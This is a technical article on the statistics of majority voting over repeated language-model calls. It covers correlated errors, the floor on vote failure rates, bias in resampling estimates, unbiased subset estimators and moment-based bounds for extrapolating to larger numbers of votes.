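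For GPT-4.1 models, the simulation reproduced 81% to 93% of the agreement on GPQA and 59% to 78% on the AIME mathematics problems. For five open-weights models, it reproduced essentially all of the agreement on both benchmarks. A cruder simulation that spread the wrong votes evenly over the wrong answers reproduced only 34% to 55% of the GPT-4.1 agreement. Most of the agreement therefore comes from particular wrong answers that a model tends to give on particular questions.

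The unexplained part for GPT-4.1 may come from how the data were collected. Its answers came from 53 people who each wrote their own prompts, while the open-weights models all ran under one protocol. A different prompt can change the answer probabilities, so votes that share a prompt will agree more than a simulation that pools several prompts predicts. The study's design does not allow this effect to be separated from a real difference between the model families. The open-weights results are the closer match for an evaluator who keeps the prompt fixed, and they support treating generations on one input as independent.

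Larger models do not necessarily make fewer consistent errors. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) calls an error self-consistent if the model's temperature-0 answer is wrong and 15 further samples all mean the same as that answer. The study compared Qwen2.5 models from 3 to 72 billion parameters and Llama models from 1 to 70 billion on science and trivia questions. Errors that varied between samples became much rarer as the models grew, while the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. If that pattern holds elsewhere, single-call error rates will fall faster with model size than the floor that remains as K grows, and voting will remove a smaller share of a larger model's errors.

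This test misses many of the inputs that make up the floor. On a hard input from the invented population, the model gives the same wrong answer 90% of the time, so it would produce 15 identical wrong samples only about 21% of the time. The count of self-consistent errors could therefore stay constant even if the floor changed.

### A model of correlated errors

A common way to describe shared failures is to assume that every call depends partly on a hidden factor that is the same for all calls on one input. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, use such a model for panels of different language models that answer true-or-false questions. Each call j gets a hidden score

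Z_j = √ρ · U + √(1 − ρ) · ξ_j

where U is the shared factor, ξ_j is noise specific to that call, and both follow a standard normal distribution. The call is wrong if its score falls below Φ⁻¹(μ_1), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. This threshold makes each call wrong with probability μ_1. The parameter ρ, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly the scores move together.

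The floor follows from the earlier argument. For a given value u of the shared factor, a call is wrong with probability

e(u) = Φ((Φ⁻¹(μ_1) − √ρ · u) / √(1 − ρ))

This is above 1/2 exactly when u is below Φ⁻¹(μ_1)/√ρ. Since U is standard normal, the share of inputs on which voting ends up wrong is

μ_∞ = Φ(Φ⁻¹(μ_1) / √ρ)

Turkmen and colleagues prove that in this model, no way of combining the votes can get below this limit. For a 1% single-call error, Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33. With ρ = 0.5, dividing by √0.5 gives −3.29, so the limit is Φ(−3.29), or 0.05%.

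| ρ | Floor for a 1% single-call error | Floor for a 0.1% single-call error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 11 per million | 0.008 per million |
| 0.5 | 500 per million | 6 per million |
| 0.7 | 2,700 per million | 110 per million |
| 0.9 | 7,100 per million | 560 per million |

The floor is very sensitive to ρ, the correlation between the hidden scores, which is easy to confuse with the correlation between the errors. When errors are rare, ρ is much higher than the error correlation. In the invented population, the errors of two calls on the same input have a correlation of about 0.21, but reproducing it in this model takes a ρ of about 0.72. That ρ gives a floor of about 0.04%, close to the true 0.05%. Using 0.21 as ρ would give a floor below one in a billion.

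Even a correctly fitted ρ can give the wrong floor. If 1.14% of inputs have e = 0.21 and the rest never fail, the single-call failure rate is 0.239%, and a second call is wrong 21% of the time after a first wrong one, just as in the invented population. The fitted model therefore gives the same floor of about 0.04%, but the true floor is zero because no input has e above 1/2. The formula's floor depends on the assumption that the factor is bell-shaped, and two calls per input are not enough to check that assumption.

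Turkmen and colleagues fitted the statistical model to the results of 12 language models on medical exam questions and found that it reproduced how often a given number of models failed on the same question. Those language models had error rates of roughly 17% to 34%, so the fit does not show that the statistical model is accurate for failure rates of one in a thousand or less.

### Votes from different models

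Since each model has its own hard inputs, combining votes from several models might correct some of the errors on those inputs. Suppose each model supplies the same number of votes and there are two possible answers. As K grows, the majority vote then fails on the inputs where the models' average error probability is above 1/2. If one of three models is wrong 90% of the time on an input and the other two almost never are, the average is about 0.3 and the vote will be right. If two of the three are wrong 90% of the time, the average is about 0.6 and the vote will be wrong, even though the third model alone would have been right.

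How much a panel helps therefore depends on how much the models' hard inputs overlap. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan and colleagues report that Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same errors on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. Suppose three models each have the make-up of the invented population, with 500 hard inputs per million, and any two share 9.6% of their hard inputs, or 48 per million. Between 48 and 144 inputs per million are then hard for at least two models, depending on how many are hard for all three. The floor drops from 0.05% to between 0.005% and 0.014%.

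Measurements on whole panels are much less encouraging. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, on three sets of 1,000 items. On the main set, all nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. On the other two sets, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points.

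Kohli measures the overlap as a number of effective votes, k/(1 + (k − 1)·r), where k is the number of models and r is the average correlation between their errors. With r = 0.39, nine models are equivalent to 2.2 independent votes, and adding more similar models could not raise this above 2.6. Weighting the votes by accuracy, or by error rates estimated for each model, recovered at most 11% of the accuracy that the panel lost to correlation. The effective number of votes depends only on pairwise correlation, so it does not determine the floor. For example, the formula gives a limit of 4.8 votes for repeated calls to one model both in the invented population and in the population where voting eventually removes every failure.

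The items were also unusually contentious. Kohli treated the majority answer of 100 human annotators as correct and drew a third of the items from those on which the annotators disagreed most. On some of these, nine models that all reject the majority answer may have a defensible reading. That would inflate the overlap compared with arithmetic problems, where the answer is not in dispute.

Turkmen and colleagues found that choosing models from different families helps a little. On the medical questions, the fitted ρ was about 0.7 to 0.8 between models of the same family and 0.4 to 0.5 between families. Five models chosen to complement one another had an error rate of 16.3%, compared with 17.0% for the five most accurate models and about 17% for the best single model. On film reviews, all the models were 91% to 96% accurate and the average ρ was 0.90. The gains there were modest because, by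 the formula for the floor, a 5% error rate can only fall to about 4.1% when ρ = 0.9.

None of these panels was tested on a task that its members almost always get right, so the overlap between models' rare failures has not been measured. The 9.6% figure probably understates the overlap, because an error counts as shared only if the second model also gave the same wrong answer every time. A question that Llama got wrong in 14 of 15 samples would not count, although a vote among Llama's samples would almost certainly fail on it.

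## Estimating the vote failure rate from stored generations

A fresh vote on one input takes K model calls, and an evaluator who wants results for several values of K needs new calls for each. Running the model n times on each input, storing the answers and simulating votes from this pool takes fewer calls. Kim and colleagues stored 16 Qwen generations per input, which took about 1.6 million calls per template. They could then simulate any number of votes, including a billion to calculate a reference value. At K = 16, a billion fresh votes would have taken 16 billion calls.

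Stored answers also make an evaluation repeatable. Dai, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Independence Aware Caching for LLM Workflows*, stored the model outputs used by a tool that repairs ambiguous programming problems, and could then rerun the tool on 100 tasks for free. Doubling the number of programs sampled per problem from 20 to 40 cost $0.84 instead of $1.68, because they paid only for the new programs.

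A simulated vote can draw its K answers from the pool with replacement, so that one stored answer may count several times, or without replacement, so that each counts at most once. When failures are rare, the two methods can give very different results.

### Drawing with replacement overstates rare failures

Drawing with replacement treats the answer frequencies in the pool as the model's true probabilities, so the result is a plug-in estimate. If 4 of 16 stored answers are wrong, each simulated vote is wrong with probability 0.25, whatever the true e(x) is.

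On the shaky input, where e = 0.1, a fresh vote of 16 fails 0.0061% of the time if ties count as failures. A pool of 16 generations contains exactly four wrong answers about 5% of the time. Votes drawn with replacement from such a pool fail 2.7% of the time, although a vote over the 16 stored answers would be correct, 12 to 4. Averaged over all the pools the model could have produced, the plug-in estimate is 0.42%, about 70 times the true value. Pools with four, five or six wrong answers make up 7% of all pools and contribute 77% of that average.

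The cause is the shape of the failure curve. When e is small, the vote failure probability rises ever more steeply as e increases. A pool that happens to overstate e therefore raises the estimate by more than a pool that understates e lowers it. The bias grows with K and shrinks slowly with n:

| Stored generations n | Votes K | True failure probability (e = 0.1) | Average plug-in estimate | Ratio |
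|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 4 | 5.23% | 7.20% | 1.4 |
| 16 | 8 | 0.50% | 1.99% | 4 |
| 16 | 16 | 0.0061% | 0.42% | 69 |
| 32 | 16 | 0.0061% | 0.12% | 20 |
| 40 | 16 | 0.0061% | 0.086% | 14 |
| 40 | 24 | 0.000085% | 0.014% | 160 |

Reducing the bias at K = 16 to 10% of the true value would take about 2,000 stored generations on this input. Adding more inputs does not reduce the bias, because the estimate for every shaky input is too high on average.

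How much this matters for μ_K depends on the other inputs. In the invented population, the true total at K = 16 is 501 failures per million, nearly all from hard inputs. On those inputs the plug-in estimate is slightly too low (99.86% instead of 99.9994%), which hardly affects the total. On the shaky inputs it gives 40 failures per million instead of 0.6, which raises the total to about 539, or 8% too high. If the 500 hard inputs were easy instead, the true total would be 0.6 failures per million, but the plug-in estimate would still average about 40, and more than 98% of it would be bias.

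### What the five-nines intervals cover

Kim and colleagues sampled with replacement from pools of 16 generations per input for Qwen, 40 for gpt-oss and 32 for Gemini, which they considered "large enough to approximate the true sampling". For the shaky input at K = 16, a pool of 16 is far too small, and a pool of 40 is also too small.

Their check on the confidence intervals could not detect this problem. They drew 100 independent sets of simulated votes, calculated a 99% interval from each, and counted how many contained the reference value. That value was the average of a billion votes simulated from the same pools, so it has the same bias as the estimates. The intervals therefore cover the failure rate of votes resampled from the stored answers, which can differ from μ_K, the failure rate of fresh votes. Kim and colleagues do not draw this conclusion, which is inferred from their procedure.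 The intervals also leave out the random variation in the answers the model gave when they built the pools. On the fruit template at K = 16, the interval extends only 1.1% either side of Qwen's estimate, so even the 8% bias of the invented population would put the true rate well outside it.

The published rates do not show how large the bias is. Suppose that 4.1% of the inputs in the sugar template had e = 0.1 and the rest never failed. The plug-in estimates for Qwen at K = 4, 8 and 16 would then average 0.295%, 0.082% and 0.017%, close to the published 0.295%, 0.074% and 0.020%. But the true failure rate at K = 16 would be 0.00025%, about 1/80 of the published rate. This extreme case is unlikely, because failures from so many inputs would probably be spread over more parameter values than Kim and colleagues observed, but a smaller bias is compatible with their data.

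The bias also distorts comparisons between models. At K = 16, it inflates the failure probability of a shaky input about 69 times with Qwen's pools of 16 and about 14 times with gpt-oss's pools of 40, which makes the comparison unfair to Qwen. Part of the measured gap between the two models on the remora template (0.061% against 0.025%) could come from the pool sizes. The relative bias also grows with K, so the plug-in failure rate falls more slowly than the true one and can seem to level off even though the true rate does not.

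Kim and colleagues could remove this bias without new model calls, because no K they report exceeds the size of its pool.

### Averaging over every subset

Researchers who test code generation met the same problem earlier. Their usual metric, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of k attempts solves a task. The obvious estimate is 1 − (1 − p̂)^k, where p̂ is the share of the n stored attempts that succeeded. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) showed that this estimate is consistently too low and replaced it with

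1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where c is the number of successful attempts. The fraction is the probability that k attempts drawn without replacement all failed. Simulations in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) confirmed that the plug-in estimate is biased and this one is not.

For example, suppose the model solves a task half the time, so that pass@2 is 75%, and the evaluator stores two attempts. Both succeed with probability 25%, both fail with probability 25%, and exactly one succeeds with probability 50%. The plug-in estimates in these three cases are 100%, 0% and 75%, so their expected value is 62.5%. Drawing both attempts without replacement gives 100%, 0% and 100%, so the expected value is the correct 75%.

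The same approach works for voting. *Compute Aligned Training* (2026) states that majority voting lacks the simple unbiased estimator that pass@k has. It stored 128 responses per problem and averaged the results of 500 votes, each drawn from the pool without replacement. Gui, Chen and Shen (2026), in *Which Answers Agree?*, define the quantity that such random draws approximate, the average result over all subsets of size K:

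U = (1 / C(n, K)) · Σ h(S), summed over every subset S of K stored generations

Here h(S) is 1 if the right answer wins the vote in S, 1/t if it ties for first with t − 1 other answers (because ties are broken at random), and 0 otherwise. They call U *Plurality-U* and prove that it is unbiased. If the n generations are independent draws from the same distribution, any K of them have the same joint distribution as K fresh generations. The expected value of h(S) is therefore the probability that a vote over K fresh generations picks the right answer, and U has the same expected value because it averages h(S) over subsets. The proof works for any fixed voting rule that ignores the order of the votes, including one that counts ties as failures.

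Averaging over all subsets also gives a lower-variance estimate than splitting the same generations into separate votes. For the shaky input, 16 generations could make two separate votes of 8, but averaging over all 12,870 subsets of 8 gives a variance about 3.5 times smaller.

For example, the eight generations on the dolphin problem, where the right answer is 25, contain 25 three times, 24.7 twice, and 24.75, 24.73 and 24.72 once each. For K = 4, there are 70 subsets. The right answer wins alone in 32 of them and ties for first in 24, with one other answer in three subsets and with three others in 21. Breaking ties at random gives an estimated accuracy of (32 + 3/2 + 21/4)/70, or 55%. Counting ties as failures gives 46%.

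For larger pools, there are too many subsets to list. A pool of 40 has about 63 billion subsets of 16. Gui and colleagues avoid listing them with an algorithm that needs only the number of times each answer occurs:

1. Fix r, the number of right answers in the subset.
2. Go through the wrong answers one at a time, keeping a table D(s, t). Each entry counts the ways to choose s generations from the wrong answers processed so far, such that no wrong answer appears more than r times and exactly t of them appear r times.
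3. For a wrong answer that occurs c times in the pool, consider every number ℓ of its copies that could be chosen, from 0 to r. There are C(c, ℓ) ways to choose them. Multiply each old entry D(s, t) by this number and add the result to the new entry for s + ℓ, raising t by one if ℓ = r.
4. After the last wrong answer, take the entries with s = K − r, multiply each by the number of ways to choose the r right answers and by 1/(t + 1) for the tie-break, and add them up. If ties count as failures, use only the entry with t = 0.
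5. Add the results for every r from 1 upwards and divide by C(n, K).

In a timing test on five pools with 64 generations per question, this was faster than drawing 2,000 random subsets in 14 of 15 settings. The exception was a pool with a median of 22 different answers per question, which makes the table large. The random draws also had a root-mean-square error of 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points, which is tolerable at an accuracy of 50% but larger than many of the failure rates in the five-nines study.

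The method works only for K ≤ n. When K = n, the pool has one subset, so each input gives the result of only one vote, the same as running the vote directly. The 500 draws in *Compute Aligned Training* therefore all contain the same 128 responses when K = 128. Estimating the failure rate for K above n requires assumptions about how e(x) varies across inputs.

Even when an estimate is unbiased, choosing the number of votes and measuring accuracy on the same samples can overstate the benefit of voting. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* calculated how accurate a model would be if each question got its best number of votes, from 1 to 64. Using the same 64 samples for both steps gave an improvement over a single call of 14 points for Qwen and 17 for Llama. After tests that split each question's samples into separate halves, the paper put the likely improvement at 10 to 12 points for Qwen and 11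 to 14 for Llama.

### Logs that record only right and wrong

Many published evaluation logs record whether each generation was right but not the answer itself. That is enough to determine the outcome of a strict majority vote, which depends only on the number of right answers. A plurality vote also depends on whether the wrong answers agree.

Gui and colleagues give the example of 20 stored generations, of which 8 are right, and a vote of 9 drawn without replacement. If the 12 wrong generations all give the same answer, the right answer needs at least 5 of the 9 votes, and the vote is right 20.5% of the time. If they all give different answers, the right answer wins whenever it gets at least 2 votes, and the vote is right 97.8% of the time. The right/wrong labels are the same in both cases. They prove that these two arrangements give the lowest and highest accuracy possible for a given set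 of labels.

The accuracy range narrows if we also know how many wrong outputs were invalid and how many answer options each question has. An invalid output, such as one with no readable answer, doesn't count as a vote, and the number of options limits how widely the wrong votes can scatter. The paper measured both effects for votes of 9 on SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions, most of them with ten options. The table gives the width of the accuracy range for four model settings, whose actual accuracies were between 39% and 66%.

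| What the log records | Width of the range, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Right or wrong | 16.28 to 33.48 |
| Also the number of invalid outputs | 11.44 to 21.47 |
| Also the number of answer options | 7.80 to 14.04 |
| The count of every answer | 0 |

These widths come from missing information, so testing more questions would not shrink them. Plurality voting never fails more often than strict-majority voting, so an evaluator who has only the labels can still report the strict-majority failure rate as an upper limit. That limit may be loose. Across 104 combinations of model and task, plurality accuracy exceeded strict-majority accuracy by a median of 5.78 points.

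Subtracting the accuracy range for K = 9 votes from the range for K = 17 mixes different arrangements of the wrong answers, although a pool can have only one. Gui and colleagues avoid this by calculating the change in accuracy for each possible arrangement and taking the smallest and largest change. This made the range for the average change on SuperGPQA about 78% narrower. They could also tell whether 17 votes were better or worse than 9 for 25% of the model–question pairs, compared with 1.9% using simple subtraction. However, the range for the average change still included zero for all four model settings, and the actual average gains were only 0.19 to 0.56 points.

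### Which outputs count as the same answer

Even with full answer counts, the estimate depends on how the evaluator extracts and compares answers. On one MATH question, a small Qwen model answered 11/2 four times and 5.5 nine times. The rule Gui and colleagues used counted these correct answers as different, which split the vote. On 500 MATH problems, merging all correct forms would have raised this model's accuracy by 0.84 points, from 54.92%. Reading only the last boxed answer, without a program that interprets mathematical expressions, lowered its accuracy to 37.36%, because 36.5% of the outputs had no usable box. For a variant of the same model that nearly always boxed its answers, the choice of extraction method changed accuracy by less than half a point.

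An evaluator can handle invalid outputs in three ways. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* drops them before drawing votes, which corresponds to a system that calls the model again until it has K readable answers. Gui and colleagues treat each one as an abstention, which uses up a call but adds no vote. The third way is to count them all as the same wrong answer. Switching from abstentions to a shared wrong answer changed accuracy by at most 0.30 points on SuperGPQA and GPQA, where invalid outputs were rare. On an older set of stored outputs, 22.64% of which were invalid, the same switch changed accuracy by up to 49 points.

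A model with a low failure rate probably produces few invalid outputs overall, but they may be concentrated on a few inputs. Suppose that on one long problem, 60% of generations reach the length limit before giving an answer and the other 40% are right. As K grows, the vote almost always succeeds if invalid outputs count as abstentions, and almost always fails if they count as votes for the same wrong answer. If one input in 10,000 is like this, the choice of rule changes the failure rate at large K by 0.01 percentage points, ten times the failure rate of a system that is 99.999% reliable.

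### Whether the stored generations are independent

Averaging over subsets of the stored generations gives the accuracy of votes within that pool, however the generations were produced. To estimate the failure rate of votes on new generations, the evaluator has to assume that the generations for each input are independent draws from the same distribution.

The usual argument for independence is that commercial interfaces process each request separately. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), which tested models on a graduate economics exam, treats its calls as independent because the service kept no state between requests and the model saw only the prompt it was sent. This rules out an earlier answer influencing a later one through the conversation, but the responses could still be dependent in ways the service does not document. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*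 (2026) notes that requests can share caches or serving routes, and that 2,000 dependent responses may contain much less information than 2,000 independent ones. An interval that ignores this dependence would be too narrow.

There is little direct evidence on this question. *Circuits of LLM Classifiers* (2026) queried eight classifiers 100 times each on 20 prompts and tested whether their answers to the same prompt were independent. The test rejected independence on one prompt, as expected from chance alone. But it compared different classifiers with each other, so it would miss dependence between successive calls to one model.

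Caching is the clearest way for independence to fail. Dai and colleagues describe a common software design that stores one response per prompt and returns it whenever that prompt recurs. A vote of 16 through such a cache would count 16 copies of one answer. In the invented population, the measured failure rate would stay at the single-call value of 0.239% for every K, although the true rate at K = 16 is 0.050%. To fix this, Dai and colleagues store a sequence of separate responses for each prompt and track which ones the program has used. A cache that answered only some of the calls would be harder to spot, because the answers could still differ from one another.

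Gui and colleagues found that none of their data sources recorded random seeds, so nobody can check from those logs whether the generations were independent. An evaluator building a new pool can make some checks possible by recording the order of the calls and the service that handled them, as *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* recommends. Collecting the generations for each input at different times would also help, because a pool from a single busy hour may reflect server conditions that later votes won't share.

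## Predicting the failure rate at a larger K than was sampled

Averaging over subsets of a pool gives an unbiased estimate of the failure rate for any K up to the number of stored generations. An evaluator may want the rate at K = 15 from two or three calls per input, or the floor. Both depend on how e(x) is distributed over the inputs, and a few calls per input reveal only part of that distribution, however many inputs the evaluator tests. The results below assume either two possible answers or a strict majority rule, so the outcome of a vote depends only on how many generations are wrong.

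### What t calls per input reveal

The k-th moment of e(x) is the average of its k-th power over the input distribution:

m_k = Σₓ P(x) · e(x)^k

m_k is also the probability that k fresh calls on a randomly chosen input are all wrong. In the invented population, m_1 (the single-call failure rate) is 0.239%, m_2 is 0.0501% and m_3 is 0.0374%.

A majority vote of three generations fails if two or three of them are wrong. On an input with error probability e, this happens with probability 3e²(1 − e) + e³ = 3e² − 2e³. Averaging over inputs gives μ_3 = 3m_2 − 2m_3, or 0.075% in the invented population. For a vote of K, the failure probability contains powers of e up to K, so μ_K is a combination of the first K moments.

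An evaluator who makes t calls on each input learns how many of them were wrong. The probability of j wrong answers out of t is the average of C(t, j) · e^j · (1 − e)^(t−j), which contains no power of e above t. Tian, Kong and Valiant (2017) use this in *Learning Populations of Parameters* to prove that two populations with the same first t moments produce data with the same distribution, for any number of inputs. The evaluator can estimate those t moments from the data. If X of the t answers to an input are wrong, C(X, k)/C(t, k) is the share of subsets of k answers that are all wrong, and its average over inputs is an unbiased estimate of m_k.

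*When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?*, a companion paper by Liu, applies this to voting. With t calls per input, the data determine μ_K for every odd K up to t. For every larger odd K, two populations can be indistinguishable from t calls per input, yet have failure rates that change by different amounts between K − 2 and K votes.

Extrapolating the observed trend is therefore risky. The paper cites an earlier finding that GPT-3.5's accuracy on multiple-choice physics questions first rose and then fell as the number of votes grew. As K grows, the effect of two extra votes on the failure probability shrinks more slowly for inputs with e near 1/2 than for other inputs, so the inputs near 1/2 account for more and more of the change. If most of them have e above 1/2, the failure rate can start to rise after a long fall.

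Knowing how many kinds of input there are would help only with enough calls per input. As *Mixtures of Experts Models* (Gormley and Frühwirth-Schnatter, 2018) explains, a population with G kinds of input has 2G − 1 unknowns (G error probabilities and G − 1 shares), and t calls per input supply t independent numbers, so t must be at least 2G − 1. The three kinds in the invented population therefore require at least five calls per input. The paper also simulates two groups with success probabilities of 0.27 and 0.82, using 500 trials each time. With 100 cases and five trials per case, the estimates clustered around the true values. With 250 cases and two trials per case, they spread along a curve of combinations that all fit the data about equally well.

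### Bounds from two calls

Liu works out what we can conclude from only two calls per input. The paper uses the success probability q, and replacing q with 1 − e gives failure rates. The formulas keep the same form because majority voting treats right and wrong answers symmetrically.

Two calls on each of very many inputs from the invented population would show both answers wrong on 0.050% of inputs, exactly one wrong on 0.378%, and both right on the rest. These shares fix m_1 and m_2 and nothing more. All four populations below would produce them:

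| Population | K = 1 | K = 3 | K = 15 | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented population | 0.239% | 0.075% | 0.050% | 0.050% |
| 1.14% of inputs have e = 0.21, the rest never fail | 0.239% | 0.129% | 0.007% | 0 |
| 0.05% of inputs always fail, the rest have e = 0.0019 | 0.239% | 0.051% | 0.050% | 0.050% |
| 0.20% of inputs have e just above 1/2, the rest have e = 0.0014 | 0.239% | 0.100% | 0.100% | 0.20% |

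Liu proves that the highest and lowest possible μ_K can be found by searching only populations with at most three kinds of input, rather than every distribution of e(x). Suppose a population has four kinds. Their shares must add up to 1 and give the right m_1 and m_2. These three equations leave one direction in which the four shares can move. The failure rate changes linearly along it, so moving forward or backward, whichever doesn't lower the failure rate, can continue until one kind disappears. The same argument works for the minimum.

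The bound can also be calculated with quadratics. If a + b·e + c·e² is at least as large as the vote failure probability for every e between 0 and 1, then its average over the population, a + b·m_1 + c·m_2, is at least μ_K. The evaluator knows this average. The lowest average among all such quadratics equals the highest failure rate that the two moments allow.

For three votes, Liu gives the answer in closed form. Only m_3 is unknown, and two inequalities limit it. Since e(e − a)² is never negative, neither is its average, and choosing a = m_2/m_1 gives m_3 ≥ m_2²/m_1. The same argument with (1 − e)(e − b)² and b = (m_1 − m_2)/(1 − m_1) gives an upper limit on m_3. Substituting both into μ_3 = 3m_2 − 2m_3 gives

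m_2 + 2(m_1 − m_2)²/(1 − m_1) ≤ μ_3 ≤ 3m_2 − 2m_2²/m_1

For the invented population, the range is 0.051% to 0.129%. The third and second populations in the table attain these two limits, so no method could narrow the range without more information. The upper limit is well below the single-call rate of 0.239%, so taking a majority vote over three calls is certain to lower the failure rate. Liu shows that three votes help whenever inputs with exactly one wrong answer are more than twice as common as inputs with two. This is equivalent to a second call being wrong less than half of the time after one wrong answer.

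The range widens as K grows. At K = 15, the two moments allow any failure rate from about 0.007% to 0.109%, a factor of about 16. For the floor, Liu's formulas give a lower limit of 0 and an upper limit of

(m_2 − m_1²) / ((m_2 − m_1²) + (1/2 − m_1)²)

which is 0.20%, four times the true floor of 0.05%.

The range for the floor is wide because the limiting failure probability jumps from 0 to 1 at e = 1/2, and a quadratic can't closely match a jump. In the last population of the table, 0.20% of inputs have e just above 1/2, and the floor is 0.20%. Lowering their e to just below 1/2 would barely change m_1 and m_2, but the floor would drop to 0. With three votes, the failure probability changes smoothly with e, so an input with e = 0.49 and one with e = 0.51 have nearly the same chance of failure.

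The upper limit of 0.20% also applies to votes far larger than anyone would run. An input with e = 0.501 would fail only about 84% of the time after 250,000 votes. At K = 15, the last population fails on about 0.100% of inputs, half its floor. An evaluator who plans to use 15 votes should therefore use the range for K = 15.

The two moments constrain the floor much more tightly when errors usually repeat. If a single call is right more than half of the time, and a second call is wrong more than half of the time after a wrong first call, the floor lies between 2m_2 − m_1 and 3m_1 − 2m_2. In the invented population, a second call is wrong only 21% of the time after a wrong first call, so the lower limit is 0.

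In that population, hard inputs account for 81% of the cases in which both calls are wrong, but two calls are not enough to distinguish them from shaky inputs that failed twice by chance.

A third call per input helps considerably. For every e, the limiting failure probability is at least e²(2e − 1) and at most e²(7 − 6e). Averaging these bounds over the inputs puts the floor between 2m_3 − m_2 and 7m_2 − 6m_3, which is 0.025% to 0.126% for the invented population. Because the lower bound is above zero, an evaluator who knows the moments exactly can prove from three calls per input that voting cannot fix some of the inputs.

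### Allowing for a finite number of inputs

In practice the evaluator estimates m_1 and m_2 from N inputs. Liu draws an ellipse around the two estimates, accounting for the correlation between them, that contains the true pair with 95% probability when N is large. The method then calculates the bounds for every pair of moments inside the ellipse and reports the lowest and highest values. The same ellipse applies to every K, so an evaluator can choose K after seeing the results without weakening the guarantee.

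The large-sample approximation is a problem when failures are rare. Among 8,192 inputs from the invented population, we would expect about 31 with one wrong answer and only 4 with two, and the estimate of m_2 would depend on those 4. If no input fails twice, the formula for the ellipse cannot be used, because it inverts a matrix that then has no inverse. With 1,000 inputs, this would happen about 61% of the time.

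### Tests on yes-or-no questions

Liu tested the method on two tasks with yes-or-no answers. QNLI asks whether a sentence answers a question, and QQP asks whether two questions are duplicates. Llama 3.1-8B, Phi-4-mini and Qwen2.5-7B each answered 8,192 examples per task five times, at temperatures of 0.2, 1.0 and 2.0. Liu estimated the moments from the first two answers and used all five to measure the accuracy of three and five votes. In all 18 settings, both observed accuracies fell inside their 95% intervals. This is a weak test because the intervals and the observations share two of the five answers.

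The intervals varied greatly in width. For Llama on QNLI at temperature 1.0, five-vote accuracy could lie anywhere from 72.9% to 86.8%. For Qwen at temperature 0.2, the range was 82.9% to 85.5%. Qwen's two answers disagreed on only 51 of the 8,192 examples, so voting could have little effect, and Liu could rule out a gain of more than half a percentage point from three or five votes. Both answers were wrong on 1,272 examples. If we take these counts as exact, the formulas above place Qwen's floor between 15.2% and 16.5%. That range is narrow for a model that is wrong 16% of the time, but its width is over a thousand times a failure rate of 0.001%.

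Liu also fixed two settings in advance and tested each on 6,144 new draws. One used Llama on longer QQP pairs, and the other used Phi on QNLI with the question's wording chosen at random for every call. The two-call method guaranteed that three votes would gain at least 0.70 and 0.72 points, respectively. With a third call on 1,024 of the draws, the measured gains were 3.22 and 4.65 points. The guarantee compares voting only with a single call in the same setting. On the same QNLI draws, one call with a fixed, direct question was right 84.3% of the time, while three votes with random wording were right 81.2% of the time.

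The test closest to a reliable system used Qwen3-14B on 496 GSM8K problems. The first two answers were both wrong on 32 problems, and exactly one was wrong on 23. From these counts, the method estimated a strict-majority failure rate between 3.4% and 14.7% at K = 9. The measured rate was 7.3% with nine calls per problem, compared with 8.1% for a single call. The two-call interval contains both rates, so it does not show whether voting helped.

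These bounds describe a population of inputs and do not identify the ones on which voting fails. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* tried to predict voting failures on individual questions from a few samples, using the agreement among the answers and the entropy of the model's token probabilities, but neither signal worked.

### Fitting a curve

An evaluator who wants a single forecast has to assume a shape for the distribution of e(x). Liu fits two shapes to the two moments. The maximum-entropy fit chooses the most spread-out density that has the right moments, which has the form exp(λe + κe²) up to a constant. The probit fit assumes that each input has a difficulty drawn from a normal distribution, and is the same model as the hidden shared factor that Turkmen and colleagues used for panels. A third option is the beta distribution, a flexible two-parameter family on the interval from 0 to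 1. Matching each to the exact m_1 and m_2 of the invented population gives these forecasts:

| | K = 3 | Floor |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum entropy | 0.052% | 0.050% |
| Probit | 0.107% | 0.044% |
| Beta | 0.116% | 0.029% |
| True value | 0.075% | 0.050% |

The maximum-entropy fit gets the floor right by luck. Because m_1 is so small and m_2 is comparatively large, its density concentrates at e = 0 and e = 1 with almost nothing in between, so it treats nearly every repeated error as coming from an input that always fails. The probit and beta fits spread the failures over intermediate values, with fewer inputs at each higher value of e, and therefore place some inputs near 1/2. None of the three fits includes a separate group of inputs at 0.9. All three would give the same forecasts for the population with e = 0.21, whose floor is 0.

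The assumed density near 1/2 also determines how quickly the forecast approaches the floor. An input with e = 0.49 and one with e = 0.51 together produce one failure on average at every odd K, so pairs like this add nothing to the excess over the floor. The excess depends instead on how steeply the density falls across 1/2, and for a smooth density it shrinks in proportion to 1/K. If no inputs have e near 1/2, it shrinks exponentially in K.

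On Liu's yes-or-no tasks, the probit forecasts missed the observed accuracy by an average of 0.21 points at three votes and 0.22 at five. The maximum-entropy forecasts missed by 1.04 and 1.22 points and nearly always overestimated accuracy. Single calls in those settings were wrong 16% to 40% of the time. An average miss of 0.2 points is four times the floor of the invented population. The tests stopped at five votes, so we can't tell from them whether either fit predicts a floor.

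Researchers have more experience extrapolating pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) uses a beta distribution to model how failure probability varies across problems, and derives a power law for large k. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, criticise the common practice of fitting a straight line to estimates on a logarithmic scale. Estimates for different k are not independent, since they come from the same samples, and their variances differ. A term that dominates at small k can also vanish at large k, in which case the line follows the wrong trend.

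Kazdan and colleagues instead fit the beta distribution directly to the number of successes on each problem, using the beta-binomial likelihood. This avoids treating a problem with no observed success as impossible, and it allows different numbers of attempts per problem. With 10,000 attempts in total, their forecasts were closer than those of earlier methods to a reference built from 10,000 attempts per problem.

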